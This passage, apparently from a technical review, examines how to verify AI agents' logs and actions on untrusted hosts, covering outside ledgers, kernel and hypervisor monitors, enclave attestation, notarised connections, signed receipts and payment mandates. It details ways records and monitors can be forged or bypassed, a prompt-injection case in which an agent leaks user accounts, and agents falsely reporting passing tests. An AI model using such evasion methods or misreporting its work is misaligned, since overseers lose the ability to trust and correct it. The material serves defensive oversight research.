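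The models in the table read runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude might have had an advantage with its own runs, but it also named the fault in 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 88% of GPT-5.5's. When the models saw only the final code, none named the fault in more than 17% of runs. A log is therefore very useful for finding out what went wrong, as long as it is accurate.

The readers were much worse at judging their evidence. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. For example, one log contained a tool's output about an unchanged test file, followed by the model's statement that all checks had passed. A quotation from the tool's output counted as corroborated, but one from the model's statement did not.

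All three models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. The standard was lenient because it accepted tool outputs, which the harness had written into the log and could have changed. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from text that the harness had not written. Five people checked a sample of 100 quotations and agreed with the automatic rule on 82. In most of the substantive disagreements, they would have given less credit, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

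For the alteration test, the researchers changed 115 logs in one place each by removing an entry, changing an entry (for example, from a failed test to a passed one), or adding an event that had not happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The results therefore apply to careful forgeries, and clumsier ones would be easier to catch.

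Claude arguably performed best, detecting half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini detected more but also flagged two in five unaltered logs. Twenty people judged the same logs, with three people assigned to each copy. The majority of each three flagged 42 of the 115 altered logs and 11 of the 115 originals.

Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a burden if forgeries were rare. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 logs out of 1,000. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about 5 of the 10 altered logs and about 51 of the 990 unaltered ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

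Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude caught the invented sentence about the tests in all 14 logs, probably because no test output accompanied it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the same sentence as the agent's report every time.

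A stronger model might catch more invented log entries that fit badly with the rest. It would improve less at detecting missing entries, because a log can be consistent and still lack an entry.

### How the second record works

Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a sandbox and put recorders inside the sandbox to capture both the model calls and the actions. They called the result a ledger, which serves here as the record kept outside the harness.

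1. The harness sends its requests to the model through a proxy, a program that passes messages on. The proxy records each request and each reply.
2. A separate recorder notes the programs that start and the files that change.
3. Both sets of entries go into a database that accepts new rows but no edits. A hash chain and a public timestamp seal them.
4. Another process copies the harness's log as the harness writes it, so that a later edit to the log file will show.
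5. After the run, a script divides the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
6. The script looks for each unit of the outside record in the harness's log. A unit that is missing from the log is an omission.
7. It then looks for each unit of the log in the outside record. A unit with no match there is an invention or a changed entry.

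Step 6 finds units that are in the outside record but not in the harness's log, and step 7 finds the reverse. A changed entry can appear in both results, because the original is missing from the log and the new version is missing from the outside record.

Suppose the model asks to email the report to the lawyer and then to a second address. If the harness leaves out the second request, step 6 detects the omission. If the harness adds a sentence in which the model says the lawyer has confirmed receipt, step 7 detects that the model never wrote it.

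Word-for-word matching can fail on honest logs because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model. The most common case is the last tool output of a run, since the run ends before the harness sends it back to the model. The researchers therefore exempted entries based on their position in the log. They rejected a draft that exempted certain phrases, because an attacker could have put those phrases into a false entry.

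The recorders, the database and the omission check took about 230 lines of code, and each log format needed another 15 to 26 lines. The proxy added roughly a millisecond to each model call.

In March, Vispute and Kadam (2026) had already proposed comparing in both directions in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, with separate logs of tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. One of their examples is an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it sent a query for Ashburn. They published no detection rates. Gruber and Hilgert describe a related check for OpenClaw, in which a tool call that appears in its log files but not in its session transcript can suggest tampering. However, both records are on the agent's machine, so an attacker who controls that machine can change them together.

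### Alterations found and false alarms

The comparison did far better than the readers.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs that the researchers falsified | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 ordinary aider runs |
| Runs driven by Claude | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs driven by DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
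| Runs driven by GPT-5.5 on three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs driven by GPT-5.5 on Cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The Claude result is weak evidence because the script could compare each altered log with its original, which an auditor would not have. In the other tests, the script read one log at a time. The 109 alterations it found in DeepSeek's runs were 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 inventions.

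In that test, the script raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it applied only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most involved an unsent last tool output, and 27 came from SWE-agent. The researchers had initially exempted that condition only for Cline's format. After reading the flagged logs, they extended the exemption to two more formats, and with all the exemptions applied, one false alarm remained. An auditor working with an unfamiliar log format should probably expect a false-alarm rate closer to 37 in 115.

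For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers finalized every rule before the first run. The script found all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing entries in 15 of those logs, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls.

To test whether the script raised no false alarms only because it was too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with outside records from other tasks. The script flagged all 199.

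The last row of the table needs a qualification. The researchers' registered scoring script could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. They found the other five after decoding the export. No unaltered log in either format caused a false alarm, bringing the total to 0 in 140 across the five harnesses. If the runs were independent, that total would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The researchers had also already studied the log formats used in the runs, so results could be worse with a sixth format.

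An AI model that knew the rules found a gap in the check, which the researchers then repaired.

### A harness that also gives the model false results

A compromised harness can write false information in the log and give the same information to the model. The proxy then records it too, so the log matches the model traffic.

The researchers built this case with mini-SWE-agent. When a test failed, their modified harness replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. They detected the change using exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they end, with zero normally meaning success. The recorder, which the harness did not control, had noted the real exit code of each test.

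The harness had a failing result to replace in 11 of the 14 runs, and the change was detectable from the exit codes in all 11. Checking the exit codes produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. None of the 11 changes would have been detectable from the model traffic alone.

The agent still fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs, so the false results did less damage to the work than the researchers had expected. In the other two, Claude correctly concluded from the harness's log that the fault remained. When it also received the outside record, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed the fault in both runs. Two runs are very few, but they illustrate how an outside record can mislead. This one contained another copy of the false test result, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

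Giving the outside record to a reader did not help much. On the runs that Claude had driven, it changed how often the models named the fault by at most two percentage points. The researchers did not ask readers to look for alterations using both records, so their evidence supports only the automatic comparison. The outside record can also be useful by itself. Claude named the fault in 86% of runs from the sandbox's record alone, compared with 91% from the harness log.

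### The model provider's copy as a witness

The comparison assumes that the operator, the party running the sandbox, is honest. The harness cannot edit the database, but the database's owner can remove the protections and rewrite it. If a company runs agents for customers and also keeps the outside record, that record is of little use to a customer who suspects the company.

The model's provider may also have a copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each was byte-for-byte identical to the proxy's. The two checks also gave the same results on the provider's copies. An operator who rewrote the model traffic in the database could therefore have been exposed.

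The provider's records of the later runs were less complete. It returned copies of 192 of Cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. Every returned copy matched, but more than a quarter of the calls had no outside confirmation. Unlike the other three harnesses, Cline and opencode receive the model's replies in a continuous stream, which may explain the difference.

Someone also has to arrange for the copies in advance. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Get chat completion*, customers can retrieve a call this way only if the request had the "store" setting switched on. The harness normally writes the request, so a compromised harness could switch the setting off. A proxy outside the harness's control could switch it back on or refuse the request.

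Whether OpenAI stores calls by default depends on which of its interfaces the harness uses. It stores calls through its Responses interface for 30 days unless the customer opts out. For customers with Zero Data Retention, it keeps no copy of ordinary calls, because it treats the storage setting as off even if a request turns it on. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it does not retain these customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing, and it mentions customers who handle health data and financial records. Some of the organisations with the most reason to check an agent may therefore have no provider's copy to check against.

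Where a copy exists, it covers only what the harness and the model sent each other. It could confirm that the model asked to email the lawyer, but not whether the email was sent, because the provider never handled it. It would also have contained the false test results from the mini-SWE-agent experiment. The provider cannot confirm exit codes because they come from the operator's recorder.

### Actions beyond the two recorders

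The comparison also requires that the harness cannot bypass the proxy or write to the outside record. In the original setup, both recorders used the same database account and the harness inherited its login details, so it could have inserted false rows, although none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers separated the accounts and closed every network route except the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

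That is good evidence that the isolation held against the harness. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine is harder to defend against, because the operating system enforces the isolation. All recorders on the agent's own machine have this weakness to some degree.

Exit codes also carry much less information than a program's output. In one GPT-5.5 run, the researchers changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output. The harness had never sent that output back to the model, so the comparison missed the change. An exit code could have shown that the test failed, but not which test or why. For an email program, an exit code of zero would show only that the program ended normally, not who received the report.

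All fourteen tasks were programming tasks that worked without network access, so none tested actions on remote services. The tightest version of the sandbox allowed traffic only to the model. An agent that sends email needs another network connection, and its principal needs another recorder on that connection. If an attacker had altered the email program to replace the lawyer's address internally, the model traffic and the harness's log would both contain the correct address. The record of programs would probably contain it too, along with an exit code of zero, so comparing the records would reveal no discrepancy.

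*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that holds the credentials an agent needs to use outside services and signs each call. Because a call cannot proceed without the signature, the component can record every such request, including those it refuses. Each entry gives the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the target and the outcome, which is only whether the component allowed the call. An edit to a local file needs no credential, so the component has to rely on the harness's report of the edit, and it labels such entries "runtime-reported". An administrator on the host can still stop the component, though this leaves a detectable gap in the record.

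Longer tasks could make the comparison harder. Each run in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, whereas an agent may work for hours. Harnesses often summarize long conversations, and aider failed to save some of those summaries even in these short runs. More summaries would probably mean more mismatches to investigate. Storage should be manageable because the outside record needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's log, although the prototype took up 2.78 times as much because it stored repeated copies.

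If someone starts the harness outside the sandbox, the outside record will contain nothing about that session, and the script will have nothing to compare. *Agentic process evidence* states that "absence is not a pass". The principal therefore needs a separate way to know how many sessions there were, such as the provider's bill for model use.

The user's instruction is harder still to verify. The proxy records the text that the harness sends to the model, but neither recorder captures what the user typed. A compromised harness could give the model a false instruction to send the report to a stranger. The model would generate the request, the email program would send the report, and the harness's log would match the outside record at every step. To detect the substitution, the user would need a copy of the original instruction that the harness had not handled.

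## Evidence produced on an untrusted host

Dai and colleagues kept their second record outside the harness, but the recorders ran on the agent's machine, where an intruder with administrator rights could have interfered with them. Moving the recorders elsewhere would help only with actions that can be seen from outside the host, such as emails passing through a mail gateway. Editing a file or running a command may leave no trace outside the host, so evidence of those actions has to come from the host itself.

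Evidence produced on an untrusted host is harder to falsify if a monitor watches the agent from a lower layer of the machine, or if the processor shields the agent from the machine's other software. For actions on remote services, another party can help prove what the service returned.

### Monitoring from the kernel

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these actions regardless of what the harness logs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. The monitor can follow agents such as Claude Code without changes to their code.

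AgentSight records both the agent's conversation with the model and its activity on the machine. The conversation is encrypted with TLS on the network, so AgentSight places probes on the library functions that handle the encryption and reads the text before they encrypt it or after they decrypt it. On the machine, it records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a script, AgentSight still attributes the script to the agent.

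A separate program on the same machine links actions to the model's replies. It checks which program started which, whether an action followed a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, web address or command from the reply appears in the action. A second language model then searches the linked events for signs of an attack.

In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged its 521 events into 37, and the second model classified it as an attack. This is a single case, and Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates.

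The monitoring itself was cheap. Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code, three times each with and without AgentSight.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average was 2.9%. These figures are rough because each task was run only three times and model response times vary, but the overhead is clearly small.

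Probes of this kind could detect an email program that replaces the lawyer's address internally. Comparing model traffic with the harness log would miss that change. A probe on the program's encryption function would read the message as it leaves, including the false address or a hidden blind copy like the one in the postmark-mcp package. This works only if the program uses an encryption library that the probes cover. Otherwise, the kernel can record the connection but not the email's recipient.

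Zheng and colleagues observe the agent at points they call "tamper-proof". That description is reasonable for an agent without administrator rights, but an intruder who has them can interfere with the monitor. *Threat Model*, from a US National Security Agency project for protecting such monitors, lists several ways to do so, including stopping the monitoring program, altering its data and deleting its eBPF programs. Even if all of these were blocked, the monitor would still depend on the kernel, and an intruder who controls the kernel can hide events from the monitor or supply false ones.

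### Moving the monitor to a hypervisor

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, describes a tradeoff in where to place a monitor. A monitor on the host can observe the host's activity in detail, but an attacker who compromises the host can also compromise the monitor. Placing the monitor on the network avoids this risk but limits it to examining traffic. The paper proposes running the host as a virtual machine and monitoring it from outside with the help of the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

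Their prototype, Livewire, relies on three properties of a hypervisor:

- **Isolation:** software in the virtual machine cannot change the monitor, even if an intruder controls the virtual machine's kernel.
- **Inspection:** the monitor can read the virtual machine's memory, processor state and disks.
- **Interposition:** the hypervisor can intercept certain operations, such as an attempt to change a protected part of memory.

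If a monitor outside the virtual machine crashes, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine until the monitor restarts. If a monitor inside the host crashes, the host usually keeps running unobserved.

The hypervisor can read memory pages and disk blocks, but these are difficult to interpret because they are not labelled as programs, files or emails. To list the running programs, the monitor must find and parse the tables kept by the virtual machine's kernel. An intruder who controls that kernel can alter the tables to hide a program.

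Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge this loss of visibility and treat all information from the virtual machine as potentially misleading. Some checks still work after an intruder compromises the kernel. The monitor can search memory for known malicious code, and the hypervisor can restrict access to devices such as the network card. The hypervisor could also record that the virtual machine connected to a mail server. But TLS would hide the recipient's address, so the monitor would have to find the unencrypted message in memory that the intruder controls.

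The principal also has to trust the hypervisor and whoever administers it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor is easier to secure than an operating system because it is simpler, and they cite hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code. A principal who runs an agent in a virtual machine on their own computer can administer the hypervisor themselves. Its record then counts as outside evidence, as long as the intruder cannot break out of the virtual machine. On a rented server, the hypervisor normally belongs to the cloud company, so this arrangement offers little protection if that company is dishonest.

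### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, protects a program from the operating system and hypervisor beneath it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks or detects attempts to change it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines this way, so a hypervisor-based monitor like Livewire cannot read their memory.

A principal elsewhere needs some way to know that the agent is really running in an enclave. Remote attestation provides this through a statement signed by the processor or its platform. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the procedure to an agent and binds the statement to a particular input and output:

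1. The platform loads the program into the enclave and computes a hash of it, called the measurement, m.
2. The program processes the input x and produces the output r.
3. The platform creates an attestation document containing m and the hash d = H(x, r).
4. It signs the document with a protected key. Certificates link this key to the manufacturer or cloud provider.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares m with the hash of the published program, and recomputes d from the input and output.

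Suppose the harness runs in an enclave on a rented server, and an intruder controls the server's operating system. If the intruder loads a different harness, the measurement changes. If they alter the input or output afterwards, d no longer matches. They also can't replace the lawyer's address in the running harness. The harness still writes its own log, but this log is much better evidence than an ordinary one because the intruder can't change the software that writes it. They can still stop the agent or discard its messages.

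Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it works correctly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the measurement as "identity, not behavior". A platform could correctly attest to a version of SWE-agent that leaves refused tool calls out of its log. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the attested program by sending it a malicious email or web page.

SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine's contents at launch, so the measurement stays the same if an agent installs a malicious email tool an hour later. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) also warns that an attested agent can "silently acquire tools".

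Some newer systems therefore check actions as well as code. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, which checks each tool call against a policy inside the enclave before the call proceeds. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a large computing cluster stayed within the limits of its authorised job. These checks give the principal information about the agent's conduct, but only for actions the system observes.

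### Physical access to the server

Enclaves defend mainly against hostile software. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP still relies on the company housing the server not to attack the hardware physically. That company usually runs the hypervisor too, so customers have to trust it with the hardware even if they don't trust its hypervisor.

Recent research has made this assumption harder to accept. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, they could sign reports that passed verification for programs running outside any enclave. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed that one brief visit to a server could be enough to undermine protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD hardware. On Intel TDX, they could make a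 machine containing a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

The manufacturers have not promised a quick fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now, but notes that closely guarded data centres offer better protection.

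Attestation has also failed without physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that can forge AMD attestation reports, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

How much the physical attacks matter depends on whom the principal distrusts. The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank worked over a network and had no physical access to its server, but the operator of an agent's machine often does. A principal who chose an enclave to avoid trusting the operator therefore needs to know where the machine is and who has access to it.

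Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a processor is in a secure location, or accept only processors on an approved list. An ordinary attestation check may not establish either fact. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to another machine. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for the attacker's server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

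### An identity document for an agent

Many agents do most of their important work through remote services and run only a fairly small harness on the operator's machine. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) presents Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a way to check such an agent even if its operator is malicious. The operator may substitute another model, change inputs or invent outputs, and the paper cites reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

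VET begins with an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. For a model, the document can give its name and web address, the proof method, and the public key of the party that signs the proofs. It can also contain hashes of the rules for turning the agent's text into a web request and extracting text from the reply. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so replacing the model changes the identifier.

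The operator then supplies a proof for each component's answer. For a tool t, the proof must establish that a pair (x, r) belongs to the relation

R_t = {(x, r) | r = t(x)},

meaning that the tool really returned r when given x. The model has a similar relation between the conversation it receives and its reply, including any tool calls.

The verifier checks every proof and whether the proofs are consistent with each other. A tool call in the model's reply must match the input to that tool, and the tool's result must appear in the next request to the model. If an intruder replaces the lawyer's address between the model and the mail service, the two proofs contain different addresses and the verifier rejects the trace. Grigor and colleagues prove that if all the proofs are sound, nobody can feasibly forge a complete trace that passes these checks.

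### Notarised connections

VET needs proof of what remote services answered, which an ordinary TLS connection does not provide. The client and server protect the data with the same secret keys, so the client could later write a false reply and encrypt it just as the server would have. A saved copy therefore can't prove to anyone else that the original reply was genuine, though the client can be sure it was.

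Grigor and colleagues use TLSNotary, which adds another party to the client's side of the connection:

1. The operator's machine opens a connection to the service with the help of a notary. Each holds only part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The two carry out the encryption jointly. The notary never learns the text, and the service does not need to change anything.
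3. When the connection ends, the notary signs a commitment, a value that fixes the content without revealing it.
4. The operator gives the verifier the relevant parts of the conversation and withholds secrets such as passwords.
5. The verifier checks these parts against the signed commitment and confirms which server took part.

For a model call, the result is evidence that a named company's server returned a particular reply to a particular request. It doesn't show that the company ran the advertised model, because VET assumes the remote services behave correctly.

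The notary must also be honest, because it could collude with the operator to produce a convincing proof of a conversation that never happened. The principal should therefore choose the notary, or at least confirm that the operator does not control it. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the role among several organisations or running the notary in an enclave. In their tests, using an enclave increased the time for a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

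Notarising a connection can only prove what happened over the network. Dai and colleagues' modified harness changed failed test results to passes. It ran the tests locally, so there was no remote response to notarise. VET can accept other kinds of proof for local tools, including an enclave's attestation, but each depends on its own assumptions.

### What the proofs cost

Grigor and colleagues compared direct calls to five models with notarised calls and with calls through an enclave proxy, which forwards messages and signs what passed through it. Each request was 500 bytes and each reply was about 1 KB.

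| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

They describe notarised calls as typically taking less than three times as long as direct ones. The ratio was well below three for the first messages, but by the 32nd message it was above three for four of the five models and almost eight for the smallest model. The time grows because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request.

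These conversations were also short by the standards of current agents. By the 32nd message, the harness would be sending about 47 KB. The researchers' own notaries allowed at most 64 KB in each direction per session, and the public notary they tested allowed 4 KB of outgoing data. A coding agent that has read a few large files, or an email with a report attached, could exceed both limits. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of a conversation, which would help with the coding agent but not the email.

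The enclave proxy was much faster, adding at most 18% in these tests. But it handles the unencrypted text, so its users depend on the enclave both to sign correctly and to protect passwords and private documents.

Purely mathematical proofs that a model computed its answer correctly would require less trust but far more computation. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, while a typical language model has billions.

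### A trading agent with proofs

To test VET in practice, the researchers built VeriTrade, a cryptocurrency trading agent. It fetches market data from CoinGecko and the prediction market Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, and places orders on a decentralised exchange.

Market data are public, so VeriTrade obtains them through an enclave proxy. It uses a notarised connection for requests to the model because they contain a secret access key and may contain a private trading strategy. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds through the proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

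Anyone with the proofs can check that a trade followed from the declared model's reply to the declared data. But they could not tell whether the operator had asked the model ten times and submitted only the preferred decision, because all ten replies would be authentic. VET also has no built-in guarantee that a proof is recent, so an operator could present an old decision to sell as a new one. Timestamps or unpredictable public values, as Grigor and colleagues suggest, could prevent this replay, but the operator could still choose among fresh replies.

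### Actions without a proof

A proof of one exchange does not show that no others took place. Suppose the harness sends the report to the lawyer over a notarised connection and gives the principal the proof. An intruder on the host then sends the same report to a stranger over an ordinary connection. The mail service accepts both emails because it does not require a notary. The proof of the first email remains valid, and the principal receives nothing about the second.

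A notarised trace, like a hash chain, protects integrity but not completeness. Grigor and colleagues state that an operator can suppress, delay or selectively disclose results. They describe their system as a first step towards an agent independent of its operator.

Checking that no action has been left out requires a list of actions from a source other than the host. VeriTrade's trades appear on a public ledger, so anyone can list all the trades from its account, ask for a proof of each, and identify any that lack one.

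For email, the mail service could supply the list. The harness could request every message sent from the account that day over a notarised connection, and the principal could trust the answer even though it came through a compromised machine. The list would cover only that account, and an intruder with permission to delete messages could remove some from it. The proof would also need a reliable date. A principal with their own access could get the same list more easily by logging in to the mail service from another device.

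### Signing proxies

A signing proxy stands between the agent and its tools and issues a signed receipt for each tool call. These receipts are most useful when anyone who might want to falsify them cannot access the signing key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the harness, the software running the agent, signs the receipts. The model cannot read the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for an email that was never sent, but a compromised harness could forge one because it holds the key.

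*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key to a separate program on the agent's machine, which passes tool calls to MCP servers and signs the results. In a test of 40 calls, the program correctly distinguished calls that succeeded, calls that failed, calls the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed.

The system also compares the agent's closing message with the receipts. In 60 live runs, it flagged 25 of 26 messages containing unsupported claims, but also 13 of 34 accurate ones. A principal who relied on these flags would catch most false claims of success but would also have to check many true ones.

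Maxwell explicitly excludes an attacker who controls the machine's kernel. Such an attacker could take the key or change calls before the proxy receives them. The proxy also misses anything that bypasses it, such as a command run directly in a shell, and it will sign a false success message from a malicious tool.

A proxy on another machine can produce an outside record, provided that the host cannot alter the proxy or obtain its signing key. The proxy would sign the request it received, including any address the intruder had substituted. The tools must refuse direct calls so that the intruder cannot bypass the proxy. The principal must also trust whoever runs the proxy. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, found that several current products put the signing key on the agent operator's infrastructure, which does not help a principal who suspects the operator.

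Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. In his design, called Sello, the service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

| Holder of the signing key | Main protection | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model cannot forge a receipt | A compromised harness |
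| Separate program on the same machine | An isolated harness cannot forge a receipt | A compromised kernel, or an action outside the proxy |
| Proxy on another machine | The host cannot forge a receipt | A dishonest proxy operator, or an action outside the proxy |
| Receiving service | Neither the host nor the agent's operator can forge a receipt | A dishonest service |

For the lawyer's email, a receipt from the mail service would be the strongest of these because the service handled the message itself. But Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello and that they have little incentive to. Actions that never reach a participating service, such as deleting a local file, produce no receipt. The log could also return ten valid receipts and omit another ten, so the owner would have to search the full log or query several independent logs.

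Sello receipts normally contain hashes of the request and reply instead of their text. An owner can use a receipt to check whether the agent sent the report to the right address, but only if they already have a copy of the request they expected.

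## Fixing the plan before the agent acts

A receipt from the mail service can show the principal where a report went. To judge whether that was right, the principal also needs to know where it should have gone. A bank customer usually has the payee's details on an invoice before opening the browser.

Someone who uses an agent often knows much less in advance about what the agent should do. A person who asks for "running shoes, size 9, under $200" leaves the agent to choose the model, the shop and the price. Those choices become the plan, and the person first sees them on a screen that the host controls. A compromised host can display a purchase from a well-known shop while it requests approval for one from the attacker's shop. It can also change the instruction before the model reads it, so the plan is wrong from the start.

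As a partial remedy, the principal can fix the plan, or at least its limits, outside the host. Another party can then refuse any action that doesn't comply. Payment companies have developed this idea in the most detail.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, a trade news report, mentions more than 60 supporting firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a web page or other text. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

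AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies the current version, which is built on mandates. A mandate is a signed document that states what the agent may buy or pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor, and sometimes the card network. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details.

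Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and a closed one authorises a single, specific purchase. If the buyer is present, only closed mandates are necessary:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
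3. The agent passes the drafts to a "trusted surface", a program without a language model that displays them to the buyer.
4. The buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token, which stands in for the card details.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the current cart and starts the payment.
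7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and confirms that it belongs to this checkout.
8. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain h = H(J), where J is the signed checkout. Changing one item or price changes h, so an attacker cannot use a payment mandate for shoes to buy a laptop. This resembles dynamic linking in bank transfers, but it covers the goods as well as the payee and the amount.

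If the buyer will be away, they approve open mandates in advance, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and submits them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider check the purchase against the limits and must reject it if they do not recognise one of them.

| Document | Signing key | Where the key is | Who checks the document before payment |
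|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant's | Merchant's systems | Merchant, by comparing its hash with the mandate |
| Open mandates, and closed ones if the buyer is present | Buyer's, or the agent provider's | Buyer's wallet, phone or browser; or the provider's servers | Merchant for the goods; credential provider and processor for the payment |
| Closed mandates if the buyer is away | Agent's | With the agent, or with a company that signs for it | The same parties, against the open mandates |

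AP2 does not require a particular device for the buyer's approval. The trusted surface can be a separate wallet, the card issuer's app, the phone's own software, a browser or an ordinary part of the agent's application. In the last case, it may run on the compromised host, where malware could display one purchase and obtain a signature for another, as it did with banking apps on a single phone. A wallet on a device that the host does not control would be much safer.

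### A pair of shoes for at most $200

AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for a purchase without the buyer present. The open checkout mandate allows one pair of gold "SuperShoe" sneakers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. Both expire after an hour. The shop charges $199, and the agent signs the closed mandates within twenty seconds.

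If the shop instead raises the price to $219 before the agent checks out, the payment mandate is for 21,900 cents, which exceeds the limit of 20,000. The credential provider refuses to issue a token, and no money moves. The limit holds even if an intruder controls the agent and has its key, because raising it requires a new open mandate signed by the buyer or the agent provider.

A payment to a different shop would also fail the credential provider's check. The merchant is responsible for checking the goods, so a dishonest Demo Merchant could ignore the mandate and ship cheaper shoes at the same price. The credential provider would probably not notice, because AP2 normally gives it only the payment details and a hash of the checkout. The signed checkout, mandates and receipts could still help the buyer in a dispute.

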